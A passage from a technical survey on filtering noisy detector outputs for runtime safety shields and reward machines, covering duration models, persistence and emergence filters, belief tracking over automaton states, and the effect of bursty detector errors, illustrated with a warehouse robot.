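Using a single ending probability involves a strong assumption about how long a proposition stays true. If a person leaves the aisle with probability 0.02 on every frame, the chance that they stay for exactly d frames is 0.98^(d − 1) × 0.02. This geometric distribution has a mean of 50 frames, but its most probable value is one frame. It is also memoryless, so someone who has stood in the aisle for a minute is exactly as likely to leave on the next frame as someone who has just arrived.

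Real people behave differently. Someone walking straight across the path is in it for about 14 frames, so their chance of leaving is close to zero at first and then rises sharply. Someone collecting goods from a shelf may stay for minutes, and becomes more likely to remain the longer they have been there.

An error in the assumed duration mainly changes how long the filter keeps reporting a person after the detector stops firing. If the ending probability is 0.002 instead of 0.02, so that the average stay is 25 seconds, two firings in a row still raise the belief to 0.70 and three raise it to 0.99. But it then takes three misses in a row, rather than two, to bring the belief below 0.5.

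A designer can replace the geometric distribution by splitting "person in path" into several states in a row, or by using a hidden semi-Markov model, which gives each state an explicit distribution of durations. Both methods need more computation and data. If the model has a minimum duration of five frames, the filter will also tend to dismiss a real person who is visible for only two.

### Filters for things that vanish and return

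The duration problem arises in robot mapping. A robot that returns to a room after a day needs to know which of the chairs and boxes on its map are still there. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016) introduced the persistence filter for this purpose in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*. In their model, a feature, such as a box, exists from its first detection until an unknown survival time T. The designer chooses a probability distribution for T, and the detector has fixed rates of misses and false alarms.

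The filter keeps two running totals. One is the probability of all the detector's outputs so far if the feature is still present. The other adds up the probabilities of the same outputs for every earlier moment at which the feature might have disappeared. Each observation updates both totals in constant time, whatever the distribution of T. To compute the belief, the filter multiplies the first total by the prior probability of surviving this long, then divides that product by the sum of the product and the second total. The belief falls gradually between observations, so a box that the robot last checked five days ago has a lower probability of still being there than one it checked five minutes ago.

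Rosen and colleagues suggest choosing the distribution by starting from the hazard rate, the rate at which surviving features disappear. A constant hazard gives an exponential distribution, the continuous-time version of the geometric one. They recommend it when nothing else is known, because any other choice would assume that surviving features are more likely to disappear at some times than at others. A hazard that starts high and then drops means that a feature that has lasted a while is probably part of the building. A hazard that falls to zero every night would suit an office that closes overnight.

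They compared the filter with an estimator that takes the latest observation as true, as the unfiltered warehouse robot does. In simulations, the persistence filter was clearly better at deciding when to remove a feature from the map, even with a general-purpose distribution that assumed little about survival times. The simple estimator had a lower average error only when the detector was very accurate or the robot seldom came back, because the filter's probability that the feature was present then fell while the feature was still there.

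*PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) obtains the distribution from the scene. A car at a traffic light will leave within seconds, while the same car in a parking space may stay for hours. A vision-language model describes the scene and the object, and a language model then estimates when a quarter of comparable objects would have moved and when three quarters would have. These two times determine a Weibull distribution, in which the probability that the object has not moved by time t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The parameter λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises over time if k is larger, and falls if k is smaller.

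The ratio of the two times determines k. A ratio of 4.8 gives a constant hazard. If a quarter of the people in a warehouse aisle left within 0.5 seconds and three quarters within 0.9 seconds, k would be about 2.7, as expected for people who walk straight across. If some people crossed and others stopped to work, so that the times were one second and one minute, k would be about 0.4, and the longer someone had been there, the more likely they would be to stay.

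In the original persistence filter, a feature that has vanished can never return, which is a serious limitation for a safety proposition. With a constant hazard, the filter is like the two-state HMM with an onset probability of zero. It can help decide when to release the robot after a person has left, but not when to stop it for the next person.

*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation by adding a second kind of filter, the emergence filter, in which a feature is absent until an unknown time and present afterwards. The system runs one kind of filter at a time, switching to the emergence filter when the belief that the feature is present falls below 0.05 and back when the belief rises above 0.95. Each filter can also combine several typical durations learned from recorded observations. With the warehouse robot's numbers and a constant hazard, these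 thresholds would act like hysteresis with three firings to switch on and three silent frames to switch off.

In a simulated room where objects came and went at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes, Perpetua's average error was 0.010, compared with 0.125 for a persistence filter that also combined several durations. The researchers then used real images of two views of a car park, taken every five minutes for over 30 days, with a standard object detector that was right about 80% to 85% of the time. On the first view, Perpetua's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on occupied and on empty spaces) was 82%. The persistence filter's was 51%, hardly better than guessing, as expected where cars keep returning.

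However, a simpler variant of the persistence filter that gives extra weight to the latest observation reached 81%. On the second view, the two filters were again within a percentage point of each other, and the simpler filter's probabilities had a lower average error (0.285 against 0.359). Most of the improvement on real data therefore seems to come from allowing features to return, and much less from modelling durations in detail.

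Switching between filters also has a drawback in Perpetua, which must simulate the time between observations to find out whether it should have switched. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that runs both filters on every observation and averages their results, weighting each by how well it fits the data and by how likely a change is at that time. The successor also discounts old observations by a constant factor at each update, so that a long history without detections cannot outweigh recent detections.

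These systems deal with changes over minutes, hours or days. They would suit a proposition such as "pallet in aisle", which a robot checks each time it passes. For "person in path", the robot makes 20 observations per second, and confirming an arrival takes about a tenth of a second. The two-state HMM already allows people to come and go, and modelling how long they stay in more detail would change little about when the robot first reacts.

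## Should the filter track propositions or the state of the automaton?

The designs described so far set each proposition to true or false before the automaton reads it, which discards any remaining uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.95, the automaton reads "no person" whether the belief that a person is in the path is 0.69 or 0.0001.

The alternative is to keep a probability for every state of the automaton instead of deciding whether each proposition is true. For the warehouse robot, this means three probabilities, one each for "clear", "person seen" and "violation". The system doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision until the shield must allow or block a command.

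### Updating the belief frame by frame

Let b(u) be the probability that the automaton is in state u before a new frame, and let P(L) be the probability that L is exactly the set of propositions that hold on that frame. The new belief in a state u′ is

new b(u′) = Σ b(u) × P(L), summed over every pair of u and L for which δ(u, L) = u′.

The filter computes the automaton's next state for every pairing of a possible previous state with a set of propositions that might hold, then adds up the probabilities of the pairings that lead to each next state. If the propositions are independent, the probability P(L) that exactly the propositions in L hold is the product of the probability of each proposition in L and one minus the probability of each proposition outside it. Li and colleagues call this method Independent Belief Updating.

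Suppose the operator has just pressed reset in a quiet aisle, so "clear" has probability 1. The detector then fires on two frames in a row while the robot drives at full speed with its shield switched off. Under the HMM from the previous section, the probability that a person is present is 0.05 on the first frame and 0.69 on the second. "Reset" and "fast" are free of error, so each frame has only two possible sets of propositions.

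A person in the first frame would move the automaton from "clear" to "person seen". The belief becomes 0.95 for "clear" and 0.05 for "person seen".

On the second frame, the 0.95 in "clear" splits again, with 0.95 × 0.31 = 0.29 staying there and 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.66 moving to "person seen". The 0.05 already in "person seen" moves to "violation" whether or not a person is still there, because the robot is driving fast without a reset. With a threshold of 0.95 on the proposition, neither firing would have moved the automaton out of "clear".

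### Tracking the person and the automaton together

The belief of 0.05 in "violation" is much too low. The update treats the two frames as unrelated, so it assigns a high probability to the person arriving between them. But someone who is in the path on the second frame was almost certainly there on the first, 50 milliseconds earlier.

To use this fact, the filter has to track combinations of the person's presence and the automaton's state. After the first firing, either a person is there and the automaton is in "person seen" (probability 0.048), or nobody is there and it is in "clear" (0.952). The table shows the calculation for the second firing, using the HMM's usual probabilities of 0.001 for an arrival, 0.02 for a departure, and 0.90 for a firing when a person is there or 0.02 when nobody is.

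| What happens on the second frame | Weight | Probability after normalising | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays | 0.048 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.042 | 0.68 | Violation |
| Person leaves | 0.048 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 | 0.0003 | Violation |
| Person arrives | 0.952 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009 | 0.01 | Person seen |
| Path stays empty | 0.952 × 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.31 | Clear |

The robot has probably broken the rule already, with a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.05.

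Joint tracking also lets later frames correct an earlier mistake. If the robot drives slowly and the detector does not fire on the second frame, the belief in "person seen" falls from 0.05 to 0.006, because the lack of a second detection is evidence that the first was false. Independent updating would raise the belief to 0.053. With independent updating, only a reset or a violation can move probability out of "person seen", so every false firing adds to it permanently. In an empty aisle, the belief would pass 0.5 within about half a minute.

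### Where the method comes from

Bartocci, Grosu and several colleagues introduced this combination of an HMM and a property automaton in 2011 to monitor software, under the name runtime verification with state estimation. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) reviews the approach. They needed to handle missing events, because checking every event slows a program down, and a program with strict time limits may have to run with its monitor off for short periods.

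The engineers first learn an HMM of the program from complete recordings. While the monitor is on, each observed event moves the property automaton and corrects the estimate of the program's hidden state. During a gap in monitoring, the HMM's transition probabilities carry that estimate forward, and the events the program probably produced move the automaton. The number of missed events is also uncertain, so the calculation uses a probability distribution for it. At the end of a gap, a low-overhead look at part of the program's state (a "peek event") can narrow down the possible automaton states.

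A camera adds false events to the missing ones, but the measurement model of an HMM covers both.

Bartocci and Grosu report that the exact calculation often added more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events themselves. One remedy was to calculate the updates in advance and store them in a table, treating nearly equal results as the same. This made the monitor fast, but greater accuracy required a larger table.

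Another was a particle filter, which represents the belief by many guesses about the current state, called particles. At each event, the filter moves every particle at random according to the transition probabilities, weights it by how likely the event would be if that guess were correct, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. More particles give a better estimate but take more time and memory.

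The warehouse robot has only six combinations to track, so it needs neither remedy. But ten uncertain propositions have 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, possible combinations of truth values, and the filter may have to consider all of them for every automaton state. Filtering the ten propositions separately would take ten two-state filters.

### What a shield can do with a belief

An ordinary shield blocks full speed whenever the automaton is in "person seen". If the shield receives a belief over the automaton's states instead, it can compute only the probability that a fast command would break the rule, which for this automaton is the probability assigned to "person seen", so the designer has to choose how much risk to accept.

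Suppose the limit is 1%. After an isolated false detection, the belief in "person seen" is 5% and the shield blocks full speed. One frame without a detection lowers the belief to 0.6%, and the robot may drive at full speed again without anyone pressing a button. With a definite automaton state, the same false detection would have stopped the robot until the operator reached it.

However, the belief falls only to about 0.001, because the firing may have been a real person who left within a frame or two. The rule still forbids driving fast after such a person has gone, and no number of silent frames can rule out that they were there. Under this model, these remainders add up to 1% after roughly 20 seconds in an empty aisle, and the robot then needs a reset. The three-in-a-row counter went 1.8 hours between false alarms, but only because it assumes that nobody was there whenever a run of firings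 is shorter than three.

Much of the remainder comes from the geometric model of how long people stay, in which one frame is the most likely duration. With a realistic minimum stay, the remainder would be far smaller. A small risk limit therefore makes the shield depend heavily on the duration model, which hardly affected the ordinary filter.

A belief-based shield also gives a weaker guarantee. It can at best bound the probability that the robot breaks the rule, whereas the usual shield guarantees that the robot never breaks it if the labels are right. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that the earlier state-estimation methods do not estimate risk conservatively. Scarbro and Mangal address this by having the shield act on a set of possible beliefs, and van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, construct finite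 automata that provably raise an alarm exactly when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold.

### Learning the automaton as well: Prob-IRM

Most recent experiments with beliefs over automaton states use reward machines. Parac and colleagues, whose coffee sensor was the example for Bayes' rule, use independent updating in the October 2026 journal version of Prob-IRM. In their simplest task, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. After one coffee detection, the belief is 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for the starting state.

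The agent also has to learn the reward machine. It observes with certainty whether each attempt succeeded or failed, but not which propositions held along the way. Prob-IRM therefore draws ten definite traces from each noisy one, sampling each truth value according to its probability. A logic-based learning program then searches for a simple reward machine that agrees with as many of these traces as possible, giving more weight to frequent traces. If the agent's final beliefs disagree too much with the outcomes, the program searches again. A neural network chooses actions from the agent's observations and current belief.

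Parac and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a reported detection is correct. Because only two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, even a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995. The false positive rate is then about a quarter of the warehouse detector's. In the main experiments, the noise affected only the sensor or sensors for the first step of the task.

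The researchers compared Prob-IRM with three other agents. One had a correct, hand-written reward machine and tracked a belief over its states. Another, ISA, learned a reward machine but treated every sensor reading as true. The third had no reward machine and used a recurrent neural network as its memory.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee, or coffee and mail | Matches the hand-written machine | Works well only without noise | Never solves it reliably |
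| Visit four places in order | Solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | Works well only without noise | Never solves it |
| Touch three moving balls in order | Close to the hand-written machine | Works well only without noise | Learns much more slowly |
| Touch three balls, with only two in a fixed order | Matches the hand-written machine | Works well only without noise | Solves it, but more slowly |
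| Touch four balls in order | Solves it at every noise level | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

ISA's failure on the last task has little to do with noise. Parac and colleagues attribute it to their training set-up, which gave the learning program so many examples at once that it ran out of time.

They also compared the belief with a threshold on single detections. All sensors had a confidence of 0.8, so every detection gave its proposition a probability of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing. This result shows a risk of applying thresholds to single detections. It is weaker evidence against a threshold placed after a temporal filter, where repeated detections can raise the probability above 0.9.

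In another test, all the sensors were noisy at once, and Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the correct reward machine. With the correct machine, small probabilities of false detections accumulated in the "task complete" state, as they do in "person seen" on the warehouse robot, and could end an attempt too early. The reward machine Prob-IRM learned slowed this accumulation.

Standing still causes a similar problem. If the agent stays on a square where the coffee probability is 0.65 and gets the same reading at each step, its belief in "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96 without new information. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments.

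With a sensor confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but they became less reliable with four and mostly failed with five. A longer task gives the sensors more chances to make a mistake, so error-free recordings of success become rare and the learning program has little to learn from. A designer who writes the safety automaton by hand avoids this problem.

### Measured error rates and likely labels: RM-VLM

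*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated sensors with a vision-language model that answers questions about images, such as "Is the drawer open?" A language model can also write the reward machine from a task description, although the main experiments used machines written by experts.

Their belief update includes two more probabilities in the sum. The first is P(L | u), the probability that the propositions in L really hold when the automaton is in state u. The second is the probability that the vision-language model would give the answers it gave if L were true, which the researchers calculate from each proposition's true and false positive rates on labelled recordings. After each image, they normalize the new belief to sum to 1.

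A small example shows how P(L | u) helps. An agent on a grid of 64 squares has to reach a red object. Six squares hold an object, and each object has a colour and a shape. The true positive rate is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 0.05. If the model detects "red" but no shape, the belief that the agent has reached a red object is 0.06, because every red object also has a shape. If it detects "red" and "circle", the belief is 0.84. In this example, agreement between two propositions in one image raises the belief much as agreement between two frames would.

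P(L | u) can also express that a condition lasts. If a drawer has been opened and a single action could close it, the probability that it is still open at the next step is close to 1. To express this, the researchers added states such as "drawer unlocked" to some of the reward machines. A false report of an open drawer then has little effect while the drawer is probably still locked.

The researchers tested the method on a simple grid, a simulated robot arm and a 3D room. It had a higher success rate than the methods without reward machines on all 12 tasks. To measure the effect of labelling errors, they compared four ways of tracking the reward machine: taking every label as true ("naive"), independent updating, their full update, and using the true labels. On the grid and in the 3D room, where the labels were very accurate, all four did about equally well. The robot arm was harder, with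 the vision-language model correctly judging whether the drawer was open in 75% of images and whether the window was fully open in only 59%. The table gives the success rates for the robot arm.

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Full update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
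| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating never did better than the naive method, so keeping a belief does not help by itself. The full update matched the true labels on three of the four tasks, but the comparison somewhat favors it because only the full update used the reward machines with the extra states. The learning algorithm also mattered. With a different algorithm and the same tracking method, the success rate for closing and locking rose from 0.53 to 0.92.

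A test on the grid gives a cleaner comparison, because every method used the same reward machine. The researchers flipped each true label with a fixed probability. In the "logic" task, the agent had to visit six objects in a specified colour order. In the "safety" task, it had to visit three colours in order while avoiding all triangles.

| Labels flipped | Logic: naive | Logic: independent | Logic: full | Safety: naive | Safety: independent | Safety: full |
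|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At the warehouse detector's false positive rate of 2%, naive tracking put the reward machine in a wrong state in 46% of "logic" attempts. Independent updating did even worse on that task because its belief spread over too many states to be useful. The full update performed best whenever there was noise, but its performance also dropped considerably.

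The full update also needs reasonable estimates of the error rates. On the "logic" task, assuming half the true flip rate did no harm. Assuming double the true rate barely lowered the success rate when 2% of labels were flipped, but reduced it from 0.52 to zero when 5% were flipped.

These studies measure whether an agent completes its task, and neither used a shield. Even the "safety" score does not distinguish an agent that stepped on a triangle from one that ran out of time. For the warehouse robot, the corresponding failures are driving fast when the rule forbids it and standing still for no reason. A method could raise the success rate mainly by reducing the standstills. The results are good evidence that a well-built belief tracks an automaton's state better than raw labels do, but they do not show how often a shield using that belief would let the robot break a rule.

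### Automata built from finished videos

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar calculation to search video for scenes that match a temporal-logic formula, such as "a school-zone sign and children are visible until the sign disappears". An object detector gives each proposition a score on every frame. The system converts each score into a probability, setting scores below a lower limit to 0 and scores above an upper limit to 1.

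For each relevant frame, the system adds one automaton state for every combination of truth values, so two propositions need four states. The probability of moving to a state is the product of the probabilities of its truth values. In one frame of the school-zone example, these are 0.62 for children alone, 0.24 for the sign alone and 0.14 for both. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the whole automaton satisfies the formula.

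The transition probabilities do not depend on the previous frame's state, so the automaton, like independent updating, fails to account for how long people or signs usually stay in view. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the detector. On Waymo driving videos, the F1 score (which combines missed and false results) for finding "A until B" scenes was 0.83 with the best detector and 0.48 with the next best.

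*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of automaton to answer questions about long videos. It adds frames until the probability that the formula holds is high enough, then passes the matching segment to a vision-language model. On difficult questions about the order of events, this raised one model's accuracy from 50% to 60%.

NeuS-QA works on finished videos, so it can take shortcuts that a shield cannot. Once it has found a segment, it can extend the segment to include earlier and later events. It also leaves out frames that contain none of the relevant propositions or that would contradict the formula. Leaving these frames out is sensible when searching for an example of a pattern, but a safety monitor has to find the frames that contradict its rule.

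Speed is another obstacle. NeuS-QA took about 936 seconds to answer a question about an hour-long video. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 64 seconds, partly by checking all the propositions in a single call to the vision-language model and skipping irrelevant or repetitive frames. On average, it used 281 frames from an hour of video, or one every 13 seconds. It labels every proposition "false" in frames that look irrelevant, without checking further, so it would not report a person in one of them.

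Checking every frame with such a model would also be too slow for the warehouse robot. Across all the test videos, the original system averaged 1,206 model calls and 550 seconds per question, or just under half a second per call. The robot travels about 90 cm during one call. Liang and colleagues suggest replacing the vision-language model with small detectors trained for particular propositions, which the warehouse robot already has.

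## What goes wrong when detector errors persist from frame to frame?

The calculations so far have assumed that the warehouse detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, but in most real detectors they are not. This dependence weakens counters, voting rules and HMMs, because they all treat each frame as new evidence.

### Why errors repeat

The robot moves only 10 cm between frames, so neighbouring images are nearly identical and a trained detector usually gives similar outputs for them. If a coat on a hook looks like a person in one frame, it will probably look like a person in the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) makes this argument about vehicle detectors. Whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and false detections tend to come from fixed parts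 of a scene seen from a particular angle.

Poor lighting can make errors persist for longer periods, because a taxiway that is dark in one frame will usually still be dark in the next thousand. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TaxiNet runway system estimated an aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

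Such streaks can be long. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a driving scene in which a detector missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames and reported a non-existent object for 24. This single example doesn't show how common such streaks are. They also vary with the setting. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) found that errors in predicting where road users will go alternate between a low-error and a high-error mode. In city traffic the fitted probability of switching was 0.5 to 0.9, so the high-error periods there were probably short.

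The length of an error streak can matter more than the overall error rate. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle that it could not always detect. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Above that, the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that the usual detection scores do not distinguish one long gap from several scattered misses.

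### The same error rate, in bursts

Suppose the warehouse detector still fires on 2% of empty frames, but a false detection is now followed by another with probability 0.8. Bursts then last five frames on average, so a new one begins on 0.4% of frames, or every 12.5 seconds. A burst reaches three frames with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the three-in-a-row rule gives a false alarm every 12.5/0.64 seconds, or about every 20 seconds, compared with every 1.8 hours when errors were independent.

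An operator who takes 30 seconds to reach the reset button would press it almost 600 times in a shift, instead of four or five. Without any filter, the operator would press it about 680 times, so the filter now helps very little. A test on shuffled images would not reveal the problem, because the false positive rate is still 0.02.

With persistent errors, each extra frame required in a run makes false alarms only 1.25 times rarer, compared with 50 times rarer with independent errors. The last column of the table uses the run-length formula and assumes that misses are still independent.

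| Firings required in a row | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, bursts | Mean wait to confirm a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 2.5 seconds | every 12.5 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 3 | every 1.8 hours | every 20 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| 4 | every 3.7 days | every 24 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 10 | effectively never | every 93 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 20 | effectively never | every 14 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
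| 29 | effectively never | every 1.8 hours | 10 seconds |

To get back to one false alarm every 1.8 hours, the rule would need 29 firings in a row. Someone walking across the path is there for only about 14 frames, so this filter could never confirm them. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, because a 10-of-15 rule reacts to every burst of ten frames and so gives a false alarm at least once every 93 seconds. If the error is more persistent, with a 0.99 chance of continuing into the next frame, three quarters of all bursts outlast even a 29-frame requirement.

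Persistent misses are more dangerous. Suppose the detector still misses a person on 10% of frames, but a miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. The three-in-a-row rule then fails to confirm about one crossing in 64, compared with one in 2,300 when misses are independent. Under the rule without memory, a filter with K_off = 5 releases the robot to full speed about every six seconds while someone stands in the aisle, instead of every hour and a half.

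*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. At the warehouse detector's miss rate, the probability of 14 consecutive misses is one in 100 trillion if they are independent, but about one in 180 with the 0.8 persistence. *The missing link* (2021) therefore calls for an explicit expression that connects single-frame error rates to the sequences that cause harm, and allows it to differ between conditions.

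### Why an HMM becomes overconfident

The two-state HMM multiplies the odds that a person is present by 45 each time the detector fires, because it uses a false-detection probability of 0.02 regardless of the previous frame. During a false burst, that probability is 0.8, so a second firing should multiply the odds by only 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1.

The table compares the HMM's belief after a long quiet spell with the belief from a filter that knows about the bursts.

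| Firings in a row | HMM assuming independent errors | Filter that knows about bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.38 |

The filter that models bursts gives the correct numbers. In this model, a person enters an empty aisle every 50 seconds on average, while a false burst of three or more frames comes every 20 seconds, so people cause fewer than a third of such runs. The first firing is stronger evidence than before because new bursts are rare, but later firings add almost no evidence.

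Motro and Ghosh give a similar example from real driving data, in which a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle. The detector's confidence was about 0.15, but they show in a simplified calculation that treating four such detections as independent would give a probability of 0.998 that the vehicle was real.

Formal verification can also assume that one missed detection does not make the next more likely. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an automatic braking system and bounds the probability of detecting an obstacle at each distance. In its model, detection depends only on the current state, not on earlier misses. If a detector keeps missing the obstacle throughout the approach, the true collision risk could exceed the calculated bound.

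### Counting the same evidence twice

A belief can also become too high when a system looks at the same thing repeatedly. In Li and colleagues' gold-mining example, the robot may dig at a spot it rates 30% likely to hold gold. Independent Belief Updating treats every dig as a new 30% chance, so after k digs the belief that the robot has obtained gold is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The belief should stay at 0.3, because either every dig at that spot yields gold or none does.

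Their alternative, Temporal Dependency Modelling, uses a learned model that takes the history of observations and directly outputs a probability for each state of the automaton, instead of updating a belief proposition by proposition. In the larger experiments, this model was a recurrent neural network. For the mining robot, a simple rule that updated the belief only on the first dig at each spot was enough.

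Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given an ideal perception model, it can produce the exact probability of every automaton state after any history. Naive tracking, Independent Belief Updating and Temporal Dependency Modelling are all consistent when the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but only Temporal Dependency Modelling is guaranteed to be consistent when the agent can observe only part of it.

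The counterexamples use a hidden fact that is true or false with equal probability and never changes. If it is true, the automaton moves to a second state and stays there. With no informative observations, the correct belief in the second state is 0.5 forever, but the Naive method can only output 0 or 1. If the first observation is uninformative and the second reveals that the fact is false, the correct belief falls from 0.5 to 0. Independent updating cannot make this correction, because the automaton has no transition out of the second state.

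The proof for Temporal Dependency Modelling is almost trivial, since the ideal model is one that outputs the correct answer. The proof does not show that a network can learn this model from a realistic amount of data.

The experiments tested that on three larger tasks:

- In Traffic Light, an agent in a grid world drives to collect a package and returns home. It incurs a delayed penalty for running a red light, but its camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the crossing.
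- In Kitchen, an agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the agent cannot check until it enters the kitchen.
- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name, out of 18 possible colours, and then enter a portal.

For each task, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour and labelled every step with the true propositions and the true automaton state. This came to 103,000 steps for Traffic Light, 397,000 for Kitchen and 3.7 million for Colour Matching. All three methods used the same recordings. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the researchers also kept training the perception models on new data while the agent learned.

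| Task | Naive | Independent Belief Updating | Temporal Dependency Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up iron pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly at the same spots | Digs at several different spots |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the crossing, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
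| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

In Traffic Light, the Naive method must output either "ran a red light" or "did not". The light is red less than half of the time, so the method always outputs "did not" when the agent reverses. In Kitchen, independent updating treats every step outside as a new 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, the estimated probability that the chore has been done at some point is 0.98, so the agent has no reason to go in. The Naive method succeeds in Kitchen partly by luck, because it assumes that no chore is done until the agent looks.

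Temporal Dependency Modelling performed about as well as an agent given the true labels. It also predicted the automaton's state most accurately on 100 test recordings of each task. In Colour Matching, the other methods' less accurate beliefs did little harm, because the agent could move closer to a pillar until it was clear whether the two had touched.

These results are strong evidence against treating linked propositions as independent. They are less direct evidence about a detector whose false detections come in bursts, because the errors in Traffic Light and Kitchen come mainly from things the agent cannot see. The joint filter from the previous section accounts for how long people stay, but a burst would still cause it to produce a wrong estimate.

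Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as a ready-made labeller for Traffic Light. With the Naive and independent methods, it was nearly as good as their trained models. But this test measured how well each method tracked the automaton, not how long wrong labels lasted.

Newer results from Parac, Ardon and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model's mistakes can be systematic. They trained small networks to reproduce the labels of Gemma-4-31B. On the simple grid, this removed nearly all the errors, raising accuracy from 99.6% to 100%, as expected if the mistakes were random. For "window fully open" on the robot arm, the model was right in 59% of images and the network in 58%, with similar precision and recall. The network had apparently learned the model's mistakes, which is possible only if similar images tend to produce the same ones. Their test with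 artificial noise flipped each label independently, so it did not cover this kind of error. Neither study measured how long runs of wrong labels last, which a filter designer needs to know.

### Remedies and their limits

A camera system can adapt the mining robot's rule of counting each spot once by using only frames that are far enough apart to be separate looks. With the 0.8 persistence, the probability of another false detection one second after the first is 0.03, close to the ordinary rate of 0.02. But three looks one second apart take two seconds, during which the robot travels 4 metres. If the robot is standing still in front of the coat, waiting does not provide a new view. Li and colleagues add that the rule is hard to apply when there is no clear list of places and the system must decide which views are similar enough to count as one.

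Another remedy is to include the fault in the HMM. The filter that models bursts has three states: "person", "no person" and "no person, false burst in progress". It avoids false confidence, but it cannot extract information that the frames do not contain, so with a threshold of 0.95 it needs about 45 uninterrupted firings to report a person. It also depends heavily on the details of the error model. If the detector fires twice, misses once and fires again, the belief jumps to 0.97, because the model assumes that a false burst rarely restarts once it has ended. A flickering false detection would break this assumption and cause a false alarm.

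Motro and Ghosh use a similar hidden state for misses. Each tracked object is either "detectable" or not, and this can change over time. In their example, a tracker's estimated probability that a car exists is 0.999, and then the detector misses the car three times in a row. The probability falls to 0.11 if the tracker treats the misses as independent, but only to 0.875 with the hidden state. This helps a robot keep track of someone it has already detected, but not someone who enters the path while the detector can't detect them.

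They also tracked false objects, using the fact that these rarely move and often disappear when the viewing angle changes. On ten scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, this raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong laser-based detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. The "detectable" state added only 0.2 and 1.3 points. A person in an aisle may also stand still, so the warehouse robot would have to rely mostly on the change of angle to tell people from false objects.

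A designer can also use separate error rates for each lasting condition, as Watson and colleagues do for bright and dark images. The system then has to identify which condition applies, and errors within one condition may still come in bursts.

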